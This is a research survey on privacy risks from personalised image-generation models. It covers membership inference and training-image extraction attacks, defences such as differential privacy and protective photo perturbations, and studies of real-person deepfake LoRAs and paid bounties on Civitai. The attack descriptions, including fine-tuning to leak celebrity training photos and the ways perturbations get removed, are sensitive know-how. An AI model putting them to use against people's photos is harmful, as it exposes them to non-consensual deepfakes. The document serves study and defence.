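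LoFIT needs the picture, its caption and the model's noise estimates, which anyone who has downloaded the model can obtain. Pang and Wang (2023), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, use the model's finished images instead of its noise estimates. They prompt the model with the picture's caption, or with one written by software if the real caption is unknown, and measure how similar the results are to the picture. A classifier trained on models they fine-tuned themselves then decides whether the picture was in the training set. On models trained on celebrity faces, the AUROC was as high as 0.95.

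These results don't quite show whether someone's photos can be recovered from a model of their own face. Cha and colleagues used general photos and Pokémon pictures, with training sets of 416 to 10,000 images. A model trained on five photos of one woman has learned her face, so a sixth photo of her might be mistaken for a training picture. Distinguishing that photo from the original five is harder than telling apart pictures of different people or scenes.

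A negative result is also weak evidence. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time* (2026) studies the same kind of test and recommends it to people who want to check whether someone used their data, but warns that a low score does not prove that a picture was left out of the training data.

An audit of chosen pictures cannot identify a model's complete training set, as *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* points out.

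Membership inference can also help extract training images. In *MGE*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a membership score to steer the generator, at chosen denoising steps, towards pictures that score as training data. The method requires no comparison with a base model. They extracted hundreds of images in about 131,000 attempts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and smaller models trained on standard image collections. They did not test personalised models.

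### Fine-tuning that exposes older photos

The attacks described so far target the photos used for fine-tuning. *Shake to Leak* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses fine-tuning to extract pictures from the base model's original training set.

The attacker prompts the base model for pictures of a named person, then fine-tunes the model on those synthetic pictures. Li and colleagues think this makes the model overfit to what it has already learned about the person, including individual training pictures. The attacker then generates 5,000 new pictures and keeps those that a membership test marks as likely copies of training pictures.

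Li and colleagues tested this attack on Stable Diffusion 1.1 with 40 celebrities. Before fine-tuning, it extracted an average of fewer than 0.5 training pictures per celebrity. After fine-tuning with a combination of DreamBooth and LoRA, it extracted an average of 15.8, and 88.7% of the pictures it marked as copies were copies. The AUROC for membership inference rose from 0.712 to 0.766.

Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures instead lowered the AUROC to 0.698, and the attack extracted nothing, so training a model on photos of a dog should not expose strangers' faces. A test closer to ordinary DreamBooth used real pictures of the same celebrities that were not in the original training set. The attack extracted 12.1 pictures per celebrity, but only about half of those marked as copies were correct.

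Each celebrity had at least 50,000 pictures in the training set, so 15.8 is at most about 0.03% of them. Li and colleagues did not test people with only a few pictures online.

### Changing the photos or the training

Before sharing a model, people can try to make it leak less of its training photos. A separate kind of protection is to alter photos before posting them, so that other people's attempts to train on them fail.

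One way to make recovery harder is to distort the photos during training. Wu and colleagues tested Cutout, which removes a square from each picture, and RandAugment, which applies random changes such as strong contrast. For four artists, the loose recovery rate fell from 35% to 8% with Cutout and to 3% with RandAugment. But the model also learned the distortions, and they judged most of its pictures unusable.

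The automatic scores show a milder loss. The image quality score fell from 0.525 to 0.487 with Cutout and to 0.479 with RandAugment, and Cutout did not reduce likeness to the training pictures. These scores may not reflect faults that are obvious to a viewer, such as a blank square in the middle of a portrait.

Another approach adds a penalty to LoRA training. *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) describes MP-LoRA, which minimises the usual loss plus a measure of how well a membership test would do. According to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), this cuts the test's success almost to chance level but lowers image quality. Unstable training causes the damage, and a revised version, SMP-LoRA, limits the instability and keeps image quality high. Both versions were built to resist membership inference rather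 than extraction.

### Differential privacy

The defences above have been tested only against particular attacks. *Differential privacy* gives a mathematical limit that holds against any attack. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two training sets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

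The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, and $\varepsilon$ is called the privacy budget. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including one photo can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is weak.

Tsai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, apply this to LoRA. For each training step, the software computes the weight change that each example $i$ asks for, $g_i$, and shortens it if it is longer than a limit $C$. It then averages the changes over a batch of $B$ examples and adds random noise $\xi$:

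$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} \text{clip}_C(g_i) + \frac{\sigma C}{B}\,\xi$$

Shortening each photo's gradient limits that photo's influence, and added noise, whose size $\sigma$ depends on the privacy budget, hides the influence that remains. LoRA trains few parameters, 0.47 million in one model, so the noise does less damage.

Tsai and colleagues measured picture quality by the distance between generated and real faces, where lower is better. On small CelebA faces, the distance was 8.4 with $\varepsilon = 10$ and 12.0 with $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with 14.3 and 18.4 for the best earlier methods. But these models learned to draw faces in general from a large collection, while a personalised model has to learn one face from a few photos. Enough noise to hide one photo among thousands can keep a model from learning a face from only five.

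Peetathawatchai, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with larger image sets than DreamBooth uses. In *Differentially Private Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Noisy Aggregated Embeddings*, they applied the standard method to Textual Inversion, using 158 works by one artist and 47 Olympic pictograms. Even with $\varepsilon = 20$, the noise prevented meaningful learning.

Peetathawatchai and colleagues instead learn a separate embedding for each picture, scale the embeddings to length 1, average them and add noise once. Replacing one picture can then move the average by at most $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of pictures. This limit is about 0.013 for 158 pictures and 0.4 for five, so the same privacy guarantee needs about 32 times as much noise with five pictures. The method captured artistic styles reasonably well, but they did not test it on faces.

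Yao tested differential privacy on LoRAs of faces and concluded that no existing defence protects the photos without ruining the model. With a method called DPDM and $\varepsilon = 2$, recognition of the attacker's pictures fell to 3.1%, while pictures made with the trigger word still scored 91%. However, Yao also reports that DPDM models could not draw Elon Musk, the example subject, even with the weaker privacy of $\varepsilon = 10$, so the 91% score may overstate how well the models draw their subjects.

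With another method, DPGM, the models drew the right person 97% of the time with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, after training on three to six photos per person. That result is impossible if the privacy guarantee covers each photo. Replacing all six photos of one person with six of another could change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. A model trained on the second person would have to draw the first more than half the time, while also drawing the second 97% of the time. Either the score counted wrong faces as matches or the noise did not provide the stated guarantee, so Yao's test does not show how well differential privacy works here.

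The guarantee also covers less than someone sharing a model of their face might expect. Peetathawatchai and colleagues point out that theirs protects each picture but not the artist's style as a whole. For a portrait model, the same kind of guarantee would protect each photo but not the person's face. Protecting the whole person would require the model to come out almost the same whether or not it had seen any photos of them, and such a model could not draw their face.

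## Photos and models altered to protect identity

People who don't want to appear in other people's models can add a protective perturbation to their photos before posting them. This is a faint change meant to make fine-tuning fail. *Anti-DreamBooth* introduced this defence for DreamBooth models of faces in 2023, and later papers build on it or compare their own methods with it.

### Training against an imagined attacker

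The owner of a photo $x$ adds a perturbation $\delta$, posts $x + \delta$ and keeps the original private. An attacker who collects the posted photos then fine-tunes a model on them. The best perturbation solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, x) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{DB}(\theta,\, x+\delta), \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \eta$$

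In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the weights $\theta^*$ that give the lowest DreamBooth loss $\mathcal{L}_{DB}$ on the altered photos. In the outer problem, the owner tries to make the resulting model estimate noise as badly as possible on the original photos. The limit $\eta$ caps the change to each pixel value so that the photo still looks normal.

The problems are hard to solve together because every change to $\delta$ also changes the model the attacker ends up with. Earlier defences against face-swapping software didn't have this difficulty because they targeted a fixed generator. *Anti-DreamBooth* handles it by alternating between training a model and altering the photos. The program starts with the base model as a stand-in for the attacker's model. In each round, it copies the stand-in and briefly trains the copy on unaltered photos of the person. It then moves every pixel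 value in the photos to be posted by a small step, in whichever direction raises the copy's error. Finally, it trains the stand-in on the altered photos, as an attacker would, before the next round.

The step size is 0.005 and the limit is 0.05, so a pixel value reaches the limit after ten steps in the same direction. The program runs 50 rounds, which takes about five minutes on an Nvidia A100.

The researchers tested this on 50 people from each of two sets of face photos, using four protected photos per person and Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the base model. They measured likeness with a face-recognition network that scores unrelated faces near 0 and identical photos at 1. On the VGGFace2 photos, protection lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.33 and raised the share of generated pictures with no detectable face from 7% to 63%. The effect was weaker on CelebA-HQ, where the score fell from 0.68 to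 0.50.

In a user study, 40 people looked at sets of six pictures generated from VGGFace2 photos and counted how many showed the right person. The average fell from 3.70 to 1.16, so about one picture in five was still recognisable.

A larger limit protects better but damages the photo more. The likeness score fell from 0.58 with a limit of 0.01 to 0.15 with a limit of 0.15. The defence also worked when the attacker replaced "sks" with another trigger word (0.30) or used a different version of Stable Diffusion from the one the program had trained against (0.31).

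### Steering the model towards another face

*Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to alter photos so that a model trained on them learns a different, chosen face. If that face turns up in someone's generated pictures, the owner of the photos has evidence that they trained on the protected photos. Broken pictures are much weaker evidence, because bad training settings also produce them.

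*Anti-DreamBooth* had tried this too, but the likeness score fell only from 0.63 to 0.57. Lee and colleagues think such attempts fail because they fit the perturbation to the model at a single point in training, and further training weakens the effect. Their method, TAFAP, covers the whole course of training.

TAFAP first trains a LoRA on photos of the target person and saves its weights after every step. It then picks a saved point at random, trains from there for eight steps on the protected photos, and compares the result with where the target's own training had got to after the same eight steps. The perturbation changes so as to reduce

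$$L = \frac{\lVert W_{i+k,p} - W_{i+k,t} \rVert^2}{\lVert W_{i+k,t} - W_{i,t} \rVert^2}$$

where $W_{i,t}$ are the target's weights at the chosen point, $W_{i+k,t}$ are the target's weights $k$ steps later, and $W_{i+k,p}$ are the weights after training on the protected photos instead. Suppose, for illustration, that there is only one weight, which starts at 2, and that the target's photos move it to 5. If the protected photos move it to 4, then $L = 1/9$. If they don't move it at all, $L = 1$. The program repeats the comparison 2,000 times.

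Lee and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 12 photos each of the protected person and the target. Without protection, the generated faces scored 0.536 for likeness to the protected person and 0.042 for likeness to the target. With protection, these scores were 0.202 and 0.393. Every picture contained a detectable face, and the faces were as clear as those from an unprotected model.

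The method needs a second face, however, and the experiments used faces from public photo collections. If the target is a real stranger, the attacker's model will draw that stranger, who may not have agreed to it either. Photos of an invented person would avoid this. Lee and colleagues also mention that the two identities sometimes blended.

### Making the face unattractive to a scoring model

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics*, return to spoiling the output and add a second signal. They train a network on a public record of which pictures people prefer, so that it predicts how much people would like a new one. One version scores the whole picture, and another scores only the face. The perturbation then has to raise

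$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{DB} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{picture} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{face}$$

where each added term grows as the predicted preference falls. Without them, the likeness score was 0.388. Replacing the preference scores with random numbers left it at 0.394, while the real scores lowered it to 0.117, so the improvement does come from the information about what people like.

These figures are for ten people from CelebA-HQ, whose unprotected photos gave a score of 0.498. *Anti-DreamBooth*'s method scored 0.332 in the same test. On ten people from VGGFace2, the new method lowered the score from 0.421 to 0.031.

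Wang and colleagues score a picture with no detectable face as 0, which lowers the average and makes the protection look stronger than it is for pictures that do contain a face. On CelebA-HQ, 28.1% of the pictures still had a face, so those pictures must have scored about 0.42 on average. That is not far below the 0.498 for unprotected photos, where every picture had a face, so on this dataset the method mostly works by preventing a face from appearing. By the same calculation, the remaining faces on VGGFace2 scored about 0.25, compared with 0.48 without protection.

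Computing the perturbation took 486 seconds and about 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than most home computers have. Wang and colleagues say the method reduces the evidence of identity but does not guarantee its removal.

### How well the protection lasts

Websites compress and resize uploaded photos. In *Anti-DreamBooth*'s tests, ordinary blurring and compression of protected photos raised the likeness score from 0.33 to as much as 0.59, close to the 0.63 for unprotected photos. *Anti-DreamBooth* describes this as a slight weakening because the generated pictures were still of poor quality, but someone worried about being recognised would have lost most of the protection.

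TAFAP had a similar problem. After some kinds of processing, likeness to the protected person rose from 0.202 to almost 0.50, against 0.536 without protection. The target's face was still faintly present, so the method might remain useful as evidence even when it no longer hides the person. Wang and colleagues also tried perturbation-removal software, using a smaller pixel limit of 0.02. Likeness rose from 0.220 to 0.375, about halfway to the unprotected level.

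Protection computed against one base model may also work poorly on another. Wang and colleagues' method scored 0.343 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.375 on FLUX, which they attribute to having computed the perturbation on an older network architecture. They give no scores for unprotected photos on these two models, so the test doesn't measure how much protection remains. The perturbation's effect also depended on the prompt. The score was 0.117 with "sks" in the prompt and 0.316 with a different rare word, so the defender benefits only while attackers keep to the common habit of using "sks".

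The most important evidence comes from art. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that makes small changes to artists' work so that models can't learn their style. Its developers surveyed 1,156 artists, and over 93% believed it protected them effectively. The developers also reported that protection stayed strong when the imitator had some of the artist's unprotected work.

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), by contrast, found that Glaze was often ineffective even when the imitator did nothing to get around it. Judges compared an imitation based on protected art with one based on unprotected art. If protection made no difference, they would prefer the first 50% of the time. With the strongest single countermeasure, they did so at a median rate of 40% across artists. Using the best of four countermeasures for each artist removed the difference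 for most of them.

Glaze's developers had claimed that imitations would succeed at most 10% of the time. Some of the gap may arise because their judges were asked whether an imitation had succeeded, without comparing it with one made from unprotected art. These tests also concern styles, which can survive small errors that would make a face look like someone else, so the rates may not apply to portraits. The weakness probably does, since both kinds of tool rely on small pixel changes that have to survive until training.

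### Why a photo already online stays exposed

The perturbation protects only the copy that contains it, so replacing an old profile picture with a protected version doesn't protect the copies that other people have already saved, and DreamBooth needs only three to five photos. Two of the studies measured the effect of leaving some of the four training photos unprotected.

| Protected photos out of four | Likeness, *Anti-DreamBooth* (VGGFace2) | Likeness, Wang and colleagues (CelebA-HQ) |
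|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.390 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.426 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.498 |

The columns are based on different people and different ways of handling missing faces, so only the trend within each column is meaningful. A single clean photo reduced the effect of *Anti-DreamBooth* by a third and that of Wang and colleagues' method by almost half. Most adults who have used social media have many clean photos online, including some that friends or employers posted.

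*Anti-DreamBooth* suggests that social media companies could protect every upload, with support from lawmakers. That would cover future photos, including those posted by friends, but not existing ones. The perturbation also can't be changed after a photo has spread, so an attacker can wait for a base model or cleaning tool that defeats it.

### A model of yourself that is harder to trace

Some people want a model of their own face. They might give an avatar service a few selfies and post only the generated portraits. Protective perturbations don't help them, since they want the training to succeed. But anyone can collect the portraits and run face recognition on them.

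*IDDM* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the training so that the portraits still look good but are harder to match to the person. The user, or a service they trust, splits eight private photos into a reference set of four and a set of four to be altered. The program then runs ten rounds of training. In each round, it briefly fine-tunes the model on the reference photos, slightly alters the other four, and continues fine-tuning on the altered ones.

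The alterations are perturbations too, with a pixel limit of 0.08, but they have a different purpose. Part of the adjustment lowers the model's error on the photos, so that they stay easy to learn. The rest lowers the likeness between the faces the model produces and the real person, as judged by four face-recognition networks. If network $m$ gives a likeness of $s_m$, the program reduces

$$S = \sum_m w_m s_m, \qquad w_m = \frac{e^{s_m/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

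With $\tau = 0.03$, the program concentrates on the network that recognises the person best. If two networks gave likenesses of 0.50 and 0.44, the first would get 88% of the weight.

The setting $\rho$ controls what share of the adjustment goes to keeping the photos easy to learn. Dai and colleagues report the results below for CelebA-HQ, using the prompt "a photo of sks person". The last column shows the distance from real photos, where lower is better.

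| Training | Likeness to the person | Distance from real photos |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DreamBooth | 0.69 | 158 |
| IDDM, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.53 | 172 |
| IDDM, $\rho = 0.3$ | 0.51 | 173 |
| IDDM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.43 | 213 |
| Ordinary DreamBooth on photos protected by *Anti-DreamBooth* | 0.38 | 315 |

Setting $\rho = 0.3$ gives most of the benefit with little loss of quality, while the strongest setting, $\rho = 0.1$, lowers quality noticeably more. Under Dai and colleagues' formula, $\rho = 0.1$ would leave none of the eight adjustment steps in each round for keeping the photos easy to learn, which may explain the larger loss.

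A likeness score doesn't show whether a search would find the person, so Dai and colleagues also measured how often seven face recognisers matched the portraits to the right person. They set each recogniser to a threshold at which it wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. On average, the recognisers matched 94% of the portraits made with ordinary DreamBooth and 62% of those made with IDDM at $\rho = 0.1$. For portraits from a second prompt, the average fell from 69% to 23%.

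Match rates varied widely around the averages. For the first prompt, one recogniser matched only 21% of the IDDM portraits and another matched 83%. Someone trying to identify the person would use the better recogniser, and if the person posts several portraits, one match is enough. IDDM makes tracing less reliable, but it does not make the portraits anonymous. The measures of usefulness cover image quality and whether a face is detectable, so they don't measure whether friends would still recognise the person.

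Dai and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only the portraits. If the user shares the model itself, an attacker can generate as many pictures as they like or study the weights, and IDDM does not guarantee protection against either.

### Editing a LoRA before others download it

A person may also want to share a model of their face but restrict what others do with it. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service for sites that host LoRA files. The owner uploads a LoRA and lists unwanted concepts, such as nudity or blood, and the site edits the file before publishing it.

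The edit works on the layers that carry the text into the picture. Let $c_t$ be the encoding of an unwanted concept and $c$ the encoding of a harmless one, such as its opposite. The site looks for a new weight change $\Delta\hat W$ that minimises

$$\lVert f(c_t;\, W + \Delta\hat W) - f(c;\, W + \Delta W) \rVert^2 + \mu\,\lVert \Delta\hat W - \Delta W \rVert^2$$

where $f$ is a layer's output, $W$ is the base model's weights and $\Delta W$ is the original LoRA. The first term makes the edited LoRA respond to the unwanted concept as the original responded to the harmless one. The second, weighted by $\mu$, keeps the edited file close to the original, so that other prompts still work.

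Blocking only one word would leave its synonyms available, so Chen and colleagues use a language model to supply related words. They also make the edit withstand small changes to the weights chosen to undermine it. The site doesn't need the training photos. Each edit takes about 14 seconds and 0.23 gigabytes of memory, which makes it practical for a site that receives thousands of files.

Chen and colleagues tested LoRAs for a 3D style, pixel art, a cat and Donald Trump on three base models. For the two styles, they edited the LoRAs to block nudity. A nudity detector scored the pictures between 0.28 and 0.74 before the edit and between 0.02 and 0.13 after it. The protection still worked when they combined an edited LoRA with each of five others.

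The evidence for real people is thinner. Chen and colleagues blocked "bloody" in the Trump LoRA and used CLIP to measure how closely the pictures matched that word. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score fell from 14.08 to 12.70, a small change on a measure they admit is insensitive to local details. They also edited a celebrity's LoRA from the sharing site Civitai to stop it producing sexual images, but they give no figures for that test. Sexual images of a real person are probably what most owners would want to block, so that test most needs a proper measurement.

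Chen and colleagues aim to make casual misuse harder, and they acknowledge that a determined attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement LoRA on pictures generated by the edited one. The main limitation is that the edit depends on the owner wanting it, and someone who uploads a LoRA of an acquaintance in order to misuse it has no reason to ask. A site could impose the edit anyway, because the process needs nothing from the uploader, but the file would still generate images of the acquaintance in every scene the site hadn't blocked.

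### Faces that people agreed to lend

In *ID-Booth*, Tomašević, Boutros and colleagues (2025) instead try to reproduce faces more faithfully. Training a face-recognition system requires many varied photos of each person, and researchers have often collected them from the web without permission. ID-Booth starts from 2,299 laboratory photos of 107 people who had agreed to be photographed. It trains a LoRA for each person and generates pictures of them in places such as a forest, a bus or a hospital.

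The method adds a third term to the DreamBooth loss. At each training step, the program estimates the finished picture and compares its face with the volunteer's photo and with a stranger's face from the class images. This term is meant to be low when the generated face is closer to the volunteer than to the stranger by a set margin. The printed formula swaps the two comparisons, which would push the face away from the volunteer, but the results suggest this is only a misprint. Generated faces scored 0.465 for likeness to the real person, compared with 0.406 for ordinary DreamBooth.

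The researchers then trained a face-recognition system and tested whether it could tell if two photos showed the same person, a task on which guessing gives 50%. Training on the laboratory photos alone gave an average accuracy of 57.5% over five tests. Adding 21 generated pictures per person raised this to 63.6%, and adding 100 raised it to 65.4%. Ordinary DreamBooth reached 61.3% and 63.4% with the same numbers of pictures, so most of the gain came simply from adding generated pictures. Even the best result is poor for face recognition, because the system had only 107 people to learn from.

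Tomašević and colleagues left out two competing methods because their developers had trained them on faces scraped from the web. They write that they do not generate images of real people who haven't consented. That consent covers the volunteers but not the people in the enormous collection of pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. The photo database dates from 2018 at the latest, four years before DreamBooth, so the volunteers can't have been told that a model would one day place them in a night club, one of the settings used in the generated images.

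### Who has to act

| Method | Who has to act | Whom or what it works against | Where it gives no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective perturbation | The person in the photo, or the site hosting it, before posting | A stranger who trains on the posted photos | The stranger has enough clean photos or can remove the perturbation |
| IDDM | Whoever trains the model, on the subject's behalf | Someone running face recognition on posted portraits | Someone else trains the model, or the file itself gets out |
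| LoRAShield | The LoRA's owner and the sharing site | People who download the file to make content the owner has blocked | The uploader is the one misusing the face |
| ID-Booth | The researchers who need face photos | The practice of scraping faces from the web | Someone trains on photos of people who haven't agreed |

Perturbing the photos is the only one of these methods that can work without the trainer's cooperation, but it has been the least dependable in tests so far. The others need the cooperation of whoever makes or uploads the model, as does differentially private training, which hides single photos but not the face. None of them protects someone if a stranger trains a LoRA at home on clean photos that are already online. If the stranger uploads the LoRA, the site can still check it without their help, using the weight-based detection described earlier, but the subject may never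 learn of one that is kept private.

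## Models of real people on Civitai

Until May 2025, people who wanted to share a model trained on another person's face mostly used Civitai, a website that has hosted user-made image generators and LoRA files since 2022. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

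In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured how many of these models depict real people. They call the ones that do "deepfake models". A deepfake is a realistic fake image of an identifiable person.

### Two ways of counting

Civitai users can tag the models they upload. Hawkins and colleagues used the site's API, which lets programs query its database, to collect every model tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that almost all of these models were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and usually had the person's name in the title, so the researchers counted every model with the tag. They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022. LoRA files made up 80% of the models.

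This count relies on uploaders to use the tag correctly, so the researchers also labelled a smaller sample from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. It contained 15,349 models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. They left out models with under 250 total downloads on Civitai or under 10 a month on Hugging Face, and included only LoRAs from Civitai. They counted a model as a deepfake model if its name or description pointed to a real person, either directly or through a role, such as "Walter White" for the actor Bryan Cranston.

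| Site | Stable Diffusion models depicting real people | Flux models depicting real people |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |
| Hugging Face | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) |

Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped that month. In December 2024 users added almost 2,400 of them, and 44.3% of the Flux LoRAs uploaded that month depicted real people.

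Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used a different marker, a "person of interest" flag in Civitai's data. In January 2025, 33,804 of the site's 221,304 adapters (small add-on files such as LoRAs) had this flag. That is very close to the count from the "Celebrity" tag, although both markers may partly depend on what uploaders wrote.

### Who the models depict

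The 96% figure comes from the hand-labelled sample, where 2,006 of 2,081 deepfake models depicted women. Each published total is two higher than the sum of its parts. In the larger collection, 6,883 models had the tag "female" and 99 had the tag "male", but most models had neither tag.

Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. Most of the subjects were film and television actors (46) or musicians (25), followed by adult performers (14) and internet personalities (13). Further down the list, more than 1,000 models had Instagram tags, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

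Wagner and Cetinic estimated how many different people the flagged files covered. They extracted names from the file titles and asked three language models for each person's full name, country, gender and profession. They kept an entry only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. This gave 8,243 people.

The language models can recognise only people with a public record, so the 8,243 can't include an unknown private person. The other counts also tend to miss private people, because an uploader is unlikely to tag a former classmate as a celebrity and a model of someone few people know is unlikely to reach 250 downloads. The studies therefore show that thousands of public figures and minor internet personalities were affected, but provide little evidence of how often people train models of acquaintances.

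### Stated purposes and training requirements

Civitai's rules at the time banned pictures of real people in any mature or suggestive context, and a person could ask the site to remove their likeness. The rules did not ban models of real people, so a model could stay online if its sample pictures were harmless, regardless of what users generated with it on their own computers.

Hawkins and colleagues looked for signs of sexual purpose in the tags and descriptions. The tag "sexy" was on 4,998 of the 34,439 models (14.5%), but only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw" ("not safe for work"). One uploader wrote that they had trained a model of an adult performer on explicit pictures and that it tended to produce explicit images too. Other uploaders asked users not to make sexual images, but had done nothing to prevent it.

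These figures may overstate or understate how many models had an explicit purpose, because "sexy" may only describe how someone looks and the rules gave uploaders a reason to hide such a purpose. In the hand-labelled sample, 257 models depicted a real person and had a name that suggested sexual content, usually because the person worked in adult films.

Money does not seem to have been uploaders' main motive. Users could tip them in Buzz, a virtual currency sold at 1,000 for a dollar, and the "Celebrity" models had received tips worth about $1,500 in total. Uploading was concentrated among a few people. Of the 2,804 users who had shared such a model, about half had shared only one, and one user had shared 975.

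The models needed little data or computing power. Many descriptions mentioned as few as 20 training images, although some of the most popular models had used around 200. One online tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from descriptions and tutorials and did not train any models. A card with that much memory is expensive for a home user. DreamBooth can also work with fewer than 20 images, as it needs only three to five.

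Wagner and Cetinic also looked at how people captioned their training photos. Many used automatic tagging software, which produces strings such as "1girl, red dress, white background". Among the models of real people whose tagging they could identify, 42.6% used tags from Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexually explicit labels. Koh and colleagues blame this kind of detailed captioning for tying a person's identity to ordinary words, so some of these models may generate their subject even without the trigger word.

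### What the metadata cannot show

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures with the models, so their study can't show how good the likenesses were or how many of the models could produce explicit images.

A download count also doesn't measure use. Someone may download a file and never open it, or generate thousands of pictures with it. One user can download several models of the same actress, so 15 million downloads does not mean 15 million users or 15 million fake images.

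The metadata also doesn't show whether the subjects consented. The researchers found no mention of consent in any description they examined, and it is implausible that thousands of actresses all agreed, but a missing statement doesn't prove that a particular person didn't consent. The data excludes models that their makers kept to themselves or shared privately.

### Paid requests for models

Civitai also ran "bounties", in which users described what they wanted, added example pictures and offered Buzz for the best result. The technology news site 404 Media covered the launch in *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* and identified at least one bounty that targeted a private person with no significant presence online.

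Ghosh and colleagues collected all 4,847 bounties publicly listed at the time, dating from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. Most (2,984) asked for a LoRA, and 1,475 asked for images. Users had awarded the prize for 84% of the bounties.

The researchers classed a bounty as explicit if Civitai had rated any of its example pictures R, X or XXX, and 43% of bounties met this criterion. They then used the language model GPT-4.1 to sort 2,752 bounties by theme, including requests for real people. Because GPT-4.1 would not process the most explicit pictures, they gave it only the titles and descriptions of the explicit bounties. One person checked every request that the model had marked as depicting someone real and rejected 23.

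A manual check of the requests that GPT-4.1 had picked out left 323 bounties for real people, about 7% of the total. The subject was a woman in 289 of them and a man in 31. Most of the subjects were actors. The true number of bounties for real people may be higher, because the other requests were not checked by hand.

Only 24 of the 323 requests were explicit, but this understates the potential for sexual use because the classification depends mainly on the example pictures. A user who wants a LoRA of an actress can illustrate the request with ordinary portraits, and the finished LoRA is not limited to that kind of picture.

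The average payment was $6.00 for explicit bounties and $5.30 for other bounties. These averages cover all subjects, not just real people. Comments on the site suggest that some requesters also paid people outside the system.

Civitai was supposed to display a notice on bounties for real people, limiting them to non-sexual images and non-commercial use and telling the person depicted how to request removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit bounties for real people but only 58.3% of the explicit ones, where it mattered most. There were only 24 explicit bounties, ten of which lacked the notice, so the exact percentage isn't very reliable.

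Four requesters said the person in the pictures was themselves or their spouse. One of them said the woman was his wife, but only after other users had questioned his request. Civitai could not check his claim, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny it.

In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for content depicting real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that such bounties, including explicit ones, were still on the site when they wrote their study.

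### The ban of May 2025

Civitai extended the ban to the whole site in May 2025. Earlier that spring, its card payment processors had pressed it to remove several kinds of sexual content, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes. At the time, Civitai kept its models of real people but stopped users from earning money with them and made them harder to find.

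The full ban followed within weeks. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes it to pressure from payment processors and to new laws in the United States and Europe. Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai presented the ban mainly as regulatory compliance rather than an ethical decision.

The two pressures are difficult to separate, but payment companies clearly had an effect of their own. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, a similar site, temporarily restricted models of real celebrities and named payment processors as the reason, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

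On 27 May, the Oxford Internet Institute, where Hawkins and colleagues did their research, added a note to its press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). The institute welcomed the decision and expected Civitai to remove all 35,000 models in the study. Wagner and Cetinic found that Civitai had deleted more than that, at least 50,000 models of real people. Uploads had continued after Hawkins and colleagues stopped counting. Five more months at December's rate would add about 12,000 models, which would explain most of the difference.

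### Copies on Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the files, and some users spent that time saving them. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that a group with hundreds of members had organised on Discord to download the models and upload them again to Hugging Face. They gave the copies generic names such as "Test model" so that a search for a celebrity on Hugging Face would not find them, and built a separate website that matched the old Civitai entries to the copies.

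404 Media compared that website with Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models and found more than 5,000 of them, about one in ten, on Hugging Face. The rest may be on other sites or in private collections, or may have disappeared. LoRAShield edits the files before publication, which would have helped only if Civitai had done it from the start, because users already had the originals by 2025.

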